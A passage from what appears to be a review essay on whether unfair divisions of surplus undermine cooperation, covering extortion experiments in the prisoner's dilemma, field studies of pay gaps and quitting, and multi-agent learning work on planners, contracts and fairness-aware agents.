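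The reason disclosure mattered is less clear. People may not mind earning less than something that has no use for money, as with computer proposers in the ultimatum game. But students also learned from the words "fixed computer program" that they couldn't negotiate. A student who thought the partner was a person might have defected in the hope of better terms, which is sensible against someone who can adjust. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human with a fixed strategy as to a computer.

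An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling participants that another student had chosen the program, could no longer change it and would keep its earnings. If participants still withheld cooperation, they couldn't be hoping for better terms from that partner. If they cooperated as much as Wang's students did with a known computer, the earlier resistance was probably a bargaining tactic.

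Some withholding also had little to do with unfairness. In the last 100 rounds of the long games with disclosure, students cooperated 76% of the time with the extortionate program and 72% of the time with the generous one. In both cases they earned less than they could have, perhaps because they hadn't worked out the best reply.

These results count against the precondition claim, since cooperation grew over 500 rounds while one side took three quarters of the surplus. However, the students couldn't leave, and Wang and colleagues note that people can't avoid extortion by such a strategy unless they can leave. If B could get 2 a round elsewhere, it would do better to leave than to comply for 1.91.

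### Replaceable partners and prizes for winning

In the experiments described so far, a computer took the larger share. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that people do the same if they have enough power over their partners. They put students into groups in which one "double player" played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. Some groups also had a third potential partner, who waited without earning anything. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap one of the active partners for the one waiting.

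The possibility of replacement changed the weaker players' outside option. A partner who refused to cooperate could be sure of at least the 10 cents a round from mutual defection if they couldn't be replaced, but could end up with nothing if they could. Double players replaced partners who cooperated in half the rounds or fewer 51% of the time, compared with 17% for those who cooperated more.

Hilbe and colleagues classified double players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10% less than their partners but their partners still earned more by cooperating more. By this definition, 13 of the 29 double players with the power to replace were extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 without it.

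| Groups with replacement | Double player's cents per interaction | Active partners' cents per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate double player | 27.1 | 16.1 |
| Other double players | 22.1 | 22.1 |

The extortioners earned 17.1 cents more than the 10 cents from mutual defection, and their partners earned 6.1 cents more, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. The students' division was nearly the same as in Press and Dyson's example with a factor of 3. Part of the gap within these groups follows from the definition of extortioners, which includes only double players who cooperated less than their partners. The definition doesn't explain why extortioners were so much more common when they could replace people, or why they earned more than other double players.

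A few partners tried to resist an extortionate double player, but most of them were soon replaced. Questionnaire answers suggest that many of the replaced students later regretted their early actions. Power made extortion much more likely among people, but 16 of the 29 double players who could have used it to extort did not do so by this definition.

A reward for doing better than one's partner can have a similar effect. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 51 pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs only one player, and in others either player, could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the other. This prize was large compared with the €14.70 each player would earn from the game if both cooperated in every round.

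Players cooperated in about 55% of rounds without the prize and 35% with it. Their average earnings from the game fell from 23 cents a round to 19. In pairs where only one player could win the prize, 10 of the 18 eligible players did. Many of the winners behaved like extortioners, although not exactly as the theory prescribes. Their partners often defected in response, but this didn't make the extortioners more cooperative later in the game. Excluding the €10 prize, the extortioners earned less than generous players in pairs without a prize, so extortion was worthwhile only because of the prize.

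Punishment can therefore make extortion unprofitable and still fail to stop it if someone outside the game rewards the winner. Becks and Milinski give the example of colleagues competing for a promotion. An employer who promotes whichever colleague outperforms the other might get less work from both.

Becks and Milinski also asked the students whether they would play again with the same partner, on a scale from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). Students whose partner was an extortioner and the only one who could win the prize gave an average of 5.1, while those with a generous partner gave 2.0. Each average comes from fewer than ten people, but the ratings suggest that some who complied would have left if they could.

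### How refusing can change an extortioner's mind

Press and Dyson assume that A's strategy is fixed and B adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fix B's strategy and let A adapt. They look for "unbending" strategies for B, against which an extortioner earns less the larger the share it tries to take. The generous strategies are among them. They forgive some defections, but the strongly generous one still defects 82% of the time after a round in which B cooperated and A defected.

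The table shows what happens when A uses different extortion factors against a B who always cooperates and against one who uses the strongly generous strategy.

| A's extortion factor | A and B if B always cooperates | A and B if B is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.60, 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.38, 1.14 |

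A gains by demanding more from a B who always cooperates, but loses by demanding more from an unbending B. If A keeps adjusting its factor to raise its own payoff against an unbending B, it will bring the factor down towards 1, and both will end up with a payoff of about 3. This happens even if A doesn't care about fairness.

At a factor of 3, B gives up about 0.41 a round by being unbending, and A loses 1.23. If A then switches to fair terms, B gets 3 a round instead of the 1.91 it would get by complying. B comes out ahead overall if A switches before about 73% of the game is over. If A never switches, B would have done better to comply.

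An unbending strategy must do more than retaliate. If B plays tit-for-tat, both players get 1 a round whether A's factor is 2 or 10, so A gains nothing by reducing it slightly. An unbending strategy keeps enough cooperation in place for A to benefit from each step towards fairer terms. Chen and Fu discuss one example that other researchers found by using an optimisation algorithm to search for strong strategies for the repeated game. Against an extortioner with a factor of 2, this strategy gets 1.5 and the extortioner gets 2. The same extortioner would get 3.5 against a B who always cooperated.

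Each side wants the other to adapt. If A insists on a factor of 3 and B on its unbending strategy, A gets 2.5 and B gets 1.5, although both could have had 3. Two negotiators who insist on incompatible terms face the same commitment problem. Chen and Fu also model cases where both sides adapt at different speeds. They find that B can learn quickly and still bring about fairness, as long as it stays partly unbending. They acknowledge that people may not recognise extortion in time, or may give up because complying brings a higher payoff in the short run.

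The experiments with fixed programs can't test this theory because the programs couldn't respond to refusal. Becks and Milinski's extortioners could respond, but the prize gave them a reason not to. In the pairs without a prize, no players seem to have behaved like extortioners, which fits the theory but doesn't show that unbending partners were the reason. A direct test would pair people who use an unbending strategy with partners who can choose how much to demand, and measure whether the demands fall.

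Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, reanalysed data from 50 people who made repeated ultimatum offers to two computer responders, one prosocial and one more selfish. He translated their choices into a game like the prisoner's dilemma and projected them into the distant future. By his analysis, people cooperated more than the selfish responder and failed to escape extortion by it. This is weak evidence about how people respond to extortion, because the participants were making offers rather than deciding whether to accept bad terms, and the selfish responder followed a formula for accepting offers, not an extortionate strategy.

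In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found that none did well in every setting. So even if an unbending strategy works well against an extortioner who adapts, B shouldn't expect it to be best against every partner.

Unbending strategies also depend on A having to deal with B. In Chen and Fu's two-player model, A can raise its payoff only by offering B better terms. If A can swap partners, it can instead replace B with someone who will comply. A then loses little from B's refusal, and B may get nothing at all.

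## Pay, attendance and quitting in real workplaces

The students who played against extortionate programs could withhold cooperation but couldn't leave, whereas employees can stay home for a day or quit. Employees may also resent earning less than a colleague, regardless of how much of the surplus the employer keeps. Most of the field evidence on refusal comes from comparisons between colleagues.

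### The same wage in an equal team and an unequal one

Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani ran a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India (*The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, 2018). They ranked the three workers in each production unit by their output at the start, then chose at random which units would have equal pay. In unequal units, the most productive worker got the highest daily wage and the least productive got the lowest. In equal units, all three got the same wage, set at the low, middle or high level depending on the unit.

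The pay differences in this experiment were small. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2018), who compare it with their own study of a US retailer in *Fairness and Frictions*, put the gap between the top and bottom wages at about 7.4%. If the lowest-ranked worker earned 100, the other two earned about 104 and 107.

This design lets the researchers compare two workers who each rank lowest in their unit and earn 100. One is in an unequal unit, where colleagues earn more, and the other is in an equal unit, where everyone earns 100. Because the researchers assigned pay at random, the two should have similar outside options on average, so any difference in behaviour must come from what their colleagues earn.

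Where workers couldn't easily tell how productive their colleagues were, unequal pay reduced attendance by 18 percentage points and output by 0.45 standard deviations. The drop in attendance amounts to four or five more missed days in a month of 25 working days. If output follows a bell curve, the drop in output would move an average worker down to about the 33rd percentile. The two effects may partly overlap, since absent workers produce nothing.

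Under a flat daily wage, a worker loses no pay that day by working more slowly, but loses a day's pay by staying home. Some absentees may have found other work, but workers in units with equal pay had the same chance to do so. The fall in attendance is therefore good evidence that people outside the laboratory also refuse deals that would benefit them. Unequal pay also made colleagues worse at cooperating when cooperation would have benefited them.

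### When workers can see the reason

Breza and colleagues found that unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or group cohesion where workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. People stayed at home in the units where they could not clearly see this. Wages followed the same rule in all the unequal units, with higher pay for workers who had produced more, so if pay should follow contribution, it was equally fair in all of them.

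The Fehr-Schmidt model depends only on payoffs, so it can't explain this result, which fits Dafoe and colleagues' suggestion that cooperation breaks down because people perceive unfairness. The result also means the fall in attendance isn't evidence that people refuse unequal pay simply because it is unequal.

The experiment may have missed a small effect, and workers might not accept a 50% pay gap even if they saw a colleague produce more. Workers who couldn't see a reason for the gap may have disliked the gap itself, or suspected favouritism and decided that hard work wouldn't be rewarded. Suspecting favouritism could lower effort even in someone who cared only about their own pay, though a month-long job probably gave workers little reason to think about future raises.

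### One cent apart before the raise, ten cents apart after

Dube and colleagues studied a retailer with more than 700 stores, where the differences in pay had no such justification. When the federal minimum wage rose in 1996 and 1997, the retailer also gave raises to many sales staff who already earned more than the new minimum. It sorted them into 15-cent pay bands and gave everyone in a band the same new wage, 10 cents above that of the band below. The table applies the 1996 formula to four workers.

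| Hourly wage before | Raise | Hourly wage after |
|---|---|---|
| $4.84 | $0.21 | $5.05 |
| $4.85 | $0.30 | $5.15 |
| $4.99 | $0.16 | $5.15 |
| $5.00 | $0.25 | $5.25 |

The first two workers were one cent apart before the raise and ten cents apart afterwards. Nothing about their work explains the wider gap, and without it they should have been about equally likely to quit. Dube and colleagues used a regression-discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden change in an outcome at an arbitrary cut-off. If quitting falls gradually as the old wage rises but drops abruptly at $4.85, the extra ten cents is probably responsible. They combined 12 such cut-offs and 6,691 raises, and found no comparable jumps in quitting in the three months before the 1996 raises. This makes it less likely that workers just above the cut-offs were already more loyal.

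Workers who landed on the higher step left less often. But they had gained relative to both what other employers paid and what their coworkers earned, and either gain could have kept them in the job. To separate the two, Dube and colleagues used the fact that coworkers' wages also jumped at the cut-offs. Suppose two workers in different stores both went from $4.90 to $5.15. The first worker's coworkers used to earn $4.99, and they all now earn the same. The second worker's coworkers used to earn $5.00, and they now earn ten cents more than that worker. The study counted as peers the people in the same store and job whose old wages were within 30 cents of the worker's own, about nine people on average.

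About 23% of workers left within three months of the raise. The estimates below show how ten cents an hour, about 2% of pay, changed that figure.

| Who gets ten cents more | Change in the share leaving within three months |
|---|---|
| The worker only | Down 5.5 percentage points |
| The worker's peers only | Up 8.9 percentage points |
| Both | Up 3.4 percentage points, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

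An equal raise is unlikely to drive anyone away, so the last figure probably reflects a small effect obscured by noise. The estimate for peers is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. A worker's own extra ten cents clearly reduced leaving when most peers were on the other side of a cut-off, but had a small and statistically insignificant effect when most were on the same side and got similar raises.

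Which peers got the extra money also mattered. Ten cents more for peers who already earned more than the worker raised the share of workers who left by about 9 percentage points. The same amount for peers who earned less raised it by only 1.5 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. These workers seem to have minded falling further behind higher-paid peers, but not having a smaller lead over lower-paid ones.

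A self-interested worker could also react to peers' raises as information about their own prospects. Workers who expected similar raises to follow should have been more likely to stay, but others might have concluded that the firm didn't value them. Dube and colleagues found no evidence that peers' raises predicted a worker's own later raises, and they calculate that even on pessimistic assumptions such learning could explain at most a fifth of the effect on quitting. They can't rule out that workers drew mistaken conclusions.

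Most of the effect appeared in the second and third months, and then it levelled off. If every worker had been equally likely to quit in any month, the gap in departures should have kept growing. Dube and colleagues suggest that the workers who minded the pay difference most left early, which would leave those willing to put up with it. However, the later estimates are less precise, partly because the peers were leaving too.

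### Finding out what colleagues earn

Workers can resent a pay gap only if they know about it or suspect it. Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, tested what happens when people find out. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of California's public employees online. The researchers told randomly selected staff at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed all the staff a few days later. The message raised the share of staff who used the site from about 20% to nearly 50%, and four fifths of the new users looked up people in their own department.

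Nobody's pay had changed, but among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who got the message were less satisfied with their pay and work, and more likely to say they would look for another job. The effect was concentrated in the bottom quarter, and rank mattered more than how far behind people were. People above the median were no more satisfied than before.

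Saying that you will look for another job is much easier than leaving. Card and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that more people left, and Dube and colleagues consider those estimates too imprecise to be conclusive. They add that the news probably spread to staff who hadn't received the message, which would hide part of any effect. Only about a fifth of the staff answered the survey.

The effect of learning about a pay gap can depend on who earns more. *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2018) reports an experiment with 2,060 employees of a large corporation in Southeast Asia. Employees worked less hard when they learned that their peers earned more than they had thought, but harder when they learned the same about their managers. Cullen and Perez-Truglia suggest career concerns may be part of the reason. Employees may hope to become managers themselves, whereas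 a peer's higher wage for the same job gives them nothing to work towards.

Other evidence is also mixed. Dube and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Charness and Kuhn and by Goerg, Kube and Zultan in which people adjusted their effort to their own wages but not systematically to their co-workers'. Several studies of ordinary employment records found that people with low relative pay were more satisfied or quit less, while others found the opposite. These records are harder to interpret because employers don't set wages at random. For example, people at a firm where colleagues earn more may also expect to advance.

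### Unequal pay or unexplained pay?

In the Indian units where people stayed at home, workers couldn't see the reason for the pay gap, and at the retailer there was no good reason for it. Dube and colleagues warn that the retailer's workers probably considered the differences unjustified, and that this may explain why gaps of 2% had such large effects. University staff who looked up a colleague's salary could at least suppose that the colleague had published more or worked there longer. So these studies support the claim that people refuse unequal pay when they see no reason for it, but they are much weaker evidence about gaps that workers understand and accept.

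The retailer's result is hard to reconcile with experiments in which people accepted low offers more readily when a random device had made them. The firm's raises also came from an impersonal formula, yet they led people to quit. One possible explanation is that the workers didn't know about the formula. Dube and colleagues have no information about what managers told workers, and a worker who saw only that a colleague had got more could easily have blamed the manager.

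A researcher could test this by giving every team the same unequal wages and telling a random half of the workers how the employer had set them. Some of that half could be told that pay followed output, and the rest that it followed an arbitrary cut-off. If both explanations kept people at work, workers probably object to suspected favouritism. If only the first did, they want pay to match contribution. The test would matter most for jobs where output is hard to measure, since employers there can't rely on workers seeing why pay differs.

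### Quitting needs somewhere to go

Dube and colleagues also model how outside jobs affect the decision to quit. In a simple version of their model, a worker who earns w and whose peers earn w_p on average leaves for any job that pays more than

w + k(w − w_p)

where k is how much the worker cares about the gap with peers, relative to their own pay. The model assumes that colleagues in the new job will earn the same as the worker. If k is 1, a worker who earns $5.15 while peers earn $5.25 will leave for anything above $5.05. A worker who cares only about money, with k at 0, will hold out for more than $5.15.

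The unfair gap therefore changes behaviour only if the worker gets an offer between $5.05 and $5.15. Without one, even a resentful worker stays, so a low quit rate doesn't show that people accept their pay. In the Indian experiment, workers could express their discontent by missing a day of work, without first finding another employer.

The retailer's staff could probably leave easily. Their average age was 23, about half were teenagers and fewer than 1% worked full time. Just over half left within nine months of the raises, many of them for reasons unrelated to the job, such as going back to school. A worker with a family and a mortgage might complain about the same ten cents but stay. The firm's records also don't show what people earned next, so it's unclear how many accepted a pay cut to leave.

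Even these workers left only slightly less often when everyone got a raise. Dube and colleagues estimate that, at nine months, a 1% raise for everyone reduced departures by about 2.3%, though the true figure could be anything from zero to 11%. They infer from this that the firm could pay about 20% less than an extra worker's output was worth, because workers wouldn't quickly find better offers. They cite research finding that employers in online labour markets had even more power. Its estimates imply that an employer who cut pay by 10% would lose less than 5% of the labour on offer, so people who find work through platforms may also stay on poor terms.

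The workers in these studies compared themselves with one another, whereas B in the running example compares itself with A. If A has several partners and takes 1.8 from each, the retail study gives little reason to expect them to leave. But if A takes 1.8 from some and 1.6 from others, those who give up 1.8 may well leave, even though A takes less overall. However, the study didn't vary the firm's share of the surplus, and sales staff probably didn't know it. People who knew the firm's share might object to it too.

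### Keeping unequal pay

An employer that loses people over pay gaps can make pay more equal, explain the differences better, or make the gaps harder to see. Card and colleagues note that about a third of US companies had contracts forbidding employees from discussing their pay. Their finding that disclosure upset people below the median without pleasing those above it suggests why. But secrecy doesn't always work. According to Dube and colleagues, managers in the Indian experiment kept wages secret, but within three weeks 87% of workers could accurately report what both colleagues in their unit earned.

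Employers can also separate workers who would otherwise compare their pay. If a firm hires its cleaners through a contractor, the cleaners may start to compare their pay with other cleaners' pay rather than the office staff's. Dube and colleagues suggest that concerns about fairness may have encouraged firms to outsource work in this way, which could help explain why inequality has grown mainly between firms, not within them. They can't test this with their data. If they are right, workers' refusals are part of the reason employers have separated workers, while the unequal pay has continued.

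## Learned incentive rules tested on artificial agents and on people

In the pay studies, people wrote the wage rules. A planner can also be a program that learns its own rule by trying out rewards and fines and tracking how agents respond. Researchers have tested such programs mainly on artificial agents that use reinforcement learning, learning by trial and error to do whatever earns them more reward. Researchers can use these simulations to test whether a rule makes agents cooperate, but they can test whether agents would accept the rule only if the agents are able to refuse it, and often they aren't.

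### A planner that looks one step ahead

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built an early planner of this kind. It watches two agents play a social dilemma and can raise or lower either agent's reward by up to 3 points each round. It tries to maximize the sum of the agents' original rewards. A fine can affect that sum only in later rounds, by changing how the agents play, so the planner can't learn much from what happens immediately after each fine.

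Baumann and colleagues get around this by having the planner predict what each agent will learn next. Agent i has a number θ_i that determines how likely it is to cooperate. After each round, it shifts θ_i by a small amount Δθ_i in whichever direction raises its expected reward, counting the planner's additions. If V is the sum of the original rewards, the planner chooses the additions that maximise

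V(θ₁ + Δθ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₁ × ∂V/∂θ₁ + Δθ₂ × ∂V/∂θ₂

In other words, it nudges each agent towards whatever behaviour raises the total.

In their prisoner's dilemma, the agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent always gets 1 less by cooperating, but raises the total by 2. The planner therefore has to make cooperation worth at least 1 more to each agent. It also loses a little for every reward or fine, so the better method depends on how often the agents cooperate. At first they cooperate a quarter of the time, so a bonus of 1.1 for cooperating averages about 0.28 per agent per round, while a fine of 1.1 for defecting averages about 0.83. Once nearly everyone cooperates, fines add up to less than bonuses because the planner rarely has to impose them. In the experiment, the planner learned to switch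 from bonuses to fines, and the amounts it handed out fell towards zero.

The table gives the probability that both agents cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4,000 rounds without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 rounds with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After 4,000 more rounds with the planner switched off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

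Whether cooperation lasted depended on the game. In the stag hunt, an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting, so neither agent had a reason to stop cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and 3.5 respectively, and at least one agent usually went back to defecting.

The planner did less well when it could only move reward from one agent to the other. Cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt. The spread of the stag hunt results is consistent with seven runs ending in almost full cooperation and three in almost none. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also fell, to 61.3%, when the planner had to estimate the value of the agents' behaviour from their play instead of calculating it exactly.

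These agents could cooperate or defect, but they couldn't leave, so they had no way to refuse an unfair scheme. Suppose the planner also moved a lump sum t from B to A in every round. B's incentives wouldn't change, so it would learn to cooperate as readily at t = 2.2 as at t = 0. The lump sum wouldn't change the total of the original rewards either, so only the small cost of making transfers would count against using it.

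### Contracts that any agent can veto

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents decide whether to change their own incentives. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do, possibly with an extra payment on signing. If any agent votes against it, they all play the original game. If everyone accepts, the transfers become part of their rewards, so nobody can break the contract. Christoffersen et al. prove that if the agents can see everything that happens and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward.

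The same proof shows that the proposer gets all the gains from the contract. The proposer has to leave each of the others with at least what it would get without a contract, and has no reason to leave them more. In the running example, A would propose a fine for defecting and a signing payment of 2 from B. B would end up with 1, exactly its outside option, and A would get 5. In equilibrium, B always accepts even though it gains nothing. If B turned down exactly 1, A would offer slightly more, and since there is no smallest amount above 1, A would have no best offer.

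This is the ultimatum game with the surplus as the prize, and the theorem gives the standard prediction for that game. People would often refuse such a contract. Someone with the average aversion to being behind would accept a payment of at most about 1.08. The two could still cooperate if A knew this limit, because A could ask for less and the total would still be 6. Some pairs would fail to cooperate if A had to guess.

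Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that the division is clearly unfair in some settings. They suggest that designers limit the size of the transfers, though this may reduce the total. Letting several agents propose contracts is not an easy remedy, because the agents may then settle on contracts that don't maximise the total. An agent might choose its own contract partly to get a better deal when another agent proposes.

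The contracts were tested in five games with two, four or eight players. In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and cleaning earns nothing. Under a contract, an agent is paid for each piece of waste it removes, and the other agents share the cost. In another game, an ambulance loses 100 points for every step it spends on the road, while the cars in front of it lose 1. The cars lose time by letting it pass, so they would veto an agreement to wait without payment, but they gain overall if the ambulance pays them enough.

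Agents find it hard to judge a contract while they are still learning to play under it, so the training method has two phases. The first imposes random contracts without a vote, so that the agents learn to play under each. The second keeps their play fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, agents with contracts earned more in total than agents who learned separately or could only give each other gifts. The exception was two-player Harvest, another apple-picking game, where the agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way.

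The right to veto probably mattered less in these experiments than in the theorem. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the contracts fined defectors but included no signing payment, so if everyone cooperated, nobody paid and all earned the same. The proposer couldn't make the lopsided offer that the theorem predicts. The main results are also group totals, so they don't show how the agents divided the gains or how often they vetoed a contract.

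### Promising away a share of future rewards

A contract that pays for particular actions takes a lot of work to write if it has to cover every situation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) propose that agents instead agree once, before they start, to share fixed proportions of their future rewards. They calculate the largest share of its own rewards that each agent can keep if cooperating is to be its best choice whatever the others do. That share is three quarters in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and two thirds in their versions of chicken and the stag hunt.

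In larger groups, it matters who gets the promised reward. Suppose three agents stand in a circle, and each can take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next agent. If every agent splits what it promises equally between the other two, it can keep only 60% of its reward. If it promises everything to the agent whose cooperation benefits it, it can keep 75%. The difference grows with the size of the circle. With ten agents, each can keep only 25% under equal splitting, but still 75% if it targets its promise. A later paper, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, applies this approach to games with many steps.

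Willis and colleagues describe these agreements as voluntary, and in their examples everyone gains by signing. That isn't guaranteed when some agents earn more than others. If A earns 10 more in every outcome of the earlier two-player prisoner's dilemma, each agent still has to promise a quarter of its reward, because the extra 10 doesn't change what A gains by defecting.

| | A gets | B gets | Total |
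|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, both defect | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Each promises a quarter, both cooperate | 10.5 | 5.5 | 16 |

A would refuse to sign, even though the agreement raises the total by 4. B could persuade A by paying it slightly more than 0.5 for signing and would still gain a lot. Calculating the smallest promise that produces cooperation doesn't reveal this problem, because the calculation compares cooperating with defecting and leaves out the choice between signing and staying out.

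### When agents dislike unequal rewards

Designers can also build a concern for fairness into the agents. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues adapted the Fehr-Schmidt formula to games with many steps. *Fairness over Equality* describes the method. Each agent keeps a running score of everyone's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. It learns from its own latest reward minus penalties for having a lower or higher score than others, averaged over all the other agents. Willis and colleagues note that this can work well if agents can punish each other. When one agent profits by taking too much, the others fall behind, and the penalty for being behind gives them a reason to punish that agent.

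*Fairness over Equality* tested what happens when some agents are bound to earn less. In its version of Harvest, ten agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly if too few are left nearby. Five agents get a reward of 0.5 per apple and the other five get 1.5. Agents can zap each other out of the game for 25 steps, but they can't leave by choice. Agents with the inequity penalties did badly. The low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

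Suppose every agent picks one apple per step and running scores shrink by a tenth each step. The scores settle at 5 for low-reward agents and 15 for the others. If α, the weight on being behind, is 1, a low-reward agent's penalty is about 5.6 per step, more than ten times its reward for an apple.

This looks like withholding by agents with unfair shares, as the refusal claim predicts. However, the designers built in the aversion to inequality, so the result isn't evidence that learning agents develop one by themselves. It does show that such an aversion can destroy cooperation that would have benefited the agents who have it. A related method, in which agents aim for a particular balance between their own rewards and others', led low-reward agents to zap high-reward ones, which narrowed the reward gap.

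The proposed correction rescales each agent's score so that 0 is its lowest so far and 1 its highest. To show why this is needed, the paper gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom gets an extra five years in every outcome because of a previous conviction. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he gets five years and the partner gets three. He seems worse off, although he is the one who defected. After rescaling, he scores 1 and the partner scores 0. The correction also makes agents with more influence over the environment care more about fairness, and lets agents estimate each other's scores without seeing everyone's rewards. With the correction, both types of agent cooperated in the unequal Harvest game and zapped less. In a coin-collecting game, agents learned faster to leave each other's coins alone.

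The correction assumes that the existing inequality is nobody's fault. That may be reasonable when agents differ in ability, but rescaling also hides inequality that a planner creates. In the running example, the transfer shifts all of an agent's payoffs by the same amount, so rescaling each agent's payoffs to its own best and worst results removes it. Even at t = 1.8, mutual cooperation gives A and B equal rescaled scores, so B has no reason to object.

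Another response is to make agents care about others' rewards as well as about equality. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) gave agents both concerns and based them on expected future rewards instead of past ones. These agents, which again had no option to leave, earned more in total than inequity-averse agents in Harvest and Cleanup and shared the rewards more equally.

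### A principal that pays as little as possible

*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) comes closer to testing participation, because agents can reject the terms and the principal who sets those terms benefits from low pay. At each step, the principal offers all agents the same share of whatever reward they collect and keeps the rest. Acting costs an agent a fixed amount. An agent that rejects the offer receives no reward and avoids this cost, so its outside option is zero. The agents differ in skill, which the principal can't observe.

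Suppose acting costs 0.1, and one agent produces 0.5 per step while a less skilled one produces 0.2. The first will work for 20% of its output, but the second needs 50%. If the principal offers both 20%, it gets 0.4 from the first agent and nothing from the second. If it offers both 50%, they both work, but it keeps only 0.35. A greedy principal will therefore leave the less skilled agent out.

A principal that learns too quickly will cut the agents' share to zero before they have learned to reject bad offers, so Tłuczek and colleagues make the principal learn much more slowly than the agents. They still expect a greedy principal to end up paying agents barely more than their costs, which would leave the agents little reason to explore and improve.

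They compared this principal with one that always offers two thirds and with two that have an extra goal. One gets a bonus for everything the agents produce. The other is penalized in proportion to the variance of everyone's wealth. The variance includes the principal's own wealth because agents who all have nothing are perfectly equal to one another, as Tłuczek and colleagues explain in a shorter version of the paper.

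The table gives averages over five runs. An equality score of 1 means the principal and both agents end up with the same wealth. The last two rows use the bonus and penalty strengths that Tłuczek and colleagues chose for their graphs.

| Principal | Coin Game: total wealth | Coin Game: equality | Coin Game: poorest party | Gather-Trade-Build: total wealth | Gather-Trade-Build: equality | Gather-Trade-Build: poorest party |
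|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 0.85 | 17.7 |
| Always offers two thirds | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 0.92 | 38.3 |
| Bonus for agents' output | 43.0 | 0.85 | 6.9 | 189.9 | 0.86 | 31.5 |
| Penalty for unequal wealth | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 0.91 | 75.5 |

In the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid, a greedy principal reduced the wealth produced by over 90%. This is the most dramatic result in this literature for the precondition claim, but resentment can't explain it, because the agents care only about their own reward. They learned to work only when their pay exceeded their costs by some margin. A principal that always offered two thirds, without taking fairness into account, produced as much wealth as the one with the variance penalty.

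It is also unclear whether the agents refused offers, because Tłuczek and colleagues don't report rejection rates. Some agents clearly accepted bad offers. The poorest party in the greedy condition ended with an average of −0.2. That party must have been an agent, since the principal can't lose money, and it would have had zero if it had rejected everything. Agents that are still learning can therefore violate even the minimal claim that agents refuse deals that leave them worse off.

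In the second, more complicated game, Gather-Trade-Build, agents gather resources, trade them and build houses. Greed reduced total wealth by about a quarter compared with the fixed offer, but the system didn't collapse. The variance penalty did far better than anything else at the strength in the table, although results varied a lot between runs. At ten times that strength, total wealth was only 152.3, less than with the fixed offer. Together, the two games suggest that unfair terms can cause large losses or smaller ones, depending on how much agents need to learn and how well they can do on small profits.

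### A federation whose members don't choose

In some methods, agents share what they have learned instead of their rewards. Earlier versions required every agent to take part. Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, argue that this requirement ignores the agents' autonomy and could make cooperation unstable. In their flexible-participation federation, each agent learns a policy for its own benefit. The federation combines the participants' policies into one that aims at a high average reward, and maintains another that aims at equal rewards. Each agent then looks for a policy that earns it a high reward while staying fairly close to both.

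Dong and colleagues prove that this process converges, and that the guarantee gets stronger as more agents take part. In a variant without a central federation, agents exchange information within smaller groups. In their experiments, both versions beat several other methods on total reward and equality, and agents that stayed out earned less for themselves.

The agents in the last finding didn't decide whether to join, so it supports voluntary participation less than it seems to. The algorithm takes the list of participants as an input, like the learning rate. The experiments therefore measure the consequences of staying out, not the reasons for it. An agent that could choose would also have a reason not to contribute, since the federation sends its combined policies to everyone, including agents that contribute nothing. A fuller test would let agents compare their earnings inside and outside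 the federation and switch whenever they liked.

### People under a learned rule

A planner that works on simple learners might fail with people, who can resent a rule or fail to understand it. Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested learned rules on people in two projects. In the first, published in 2022, they trained a program to redistribute money in a public goods game and rewarded it for winning players' votes. In the second, they rewarded the program for the total amount that players took home, and used a pot that could grow or run out instead of a fixed one.

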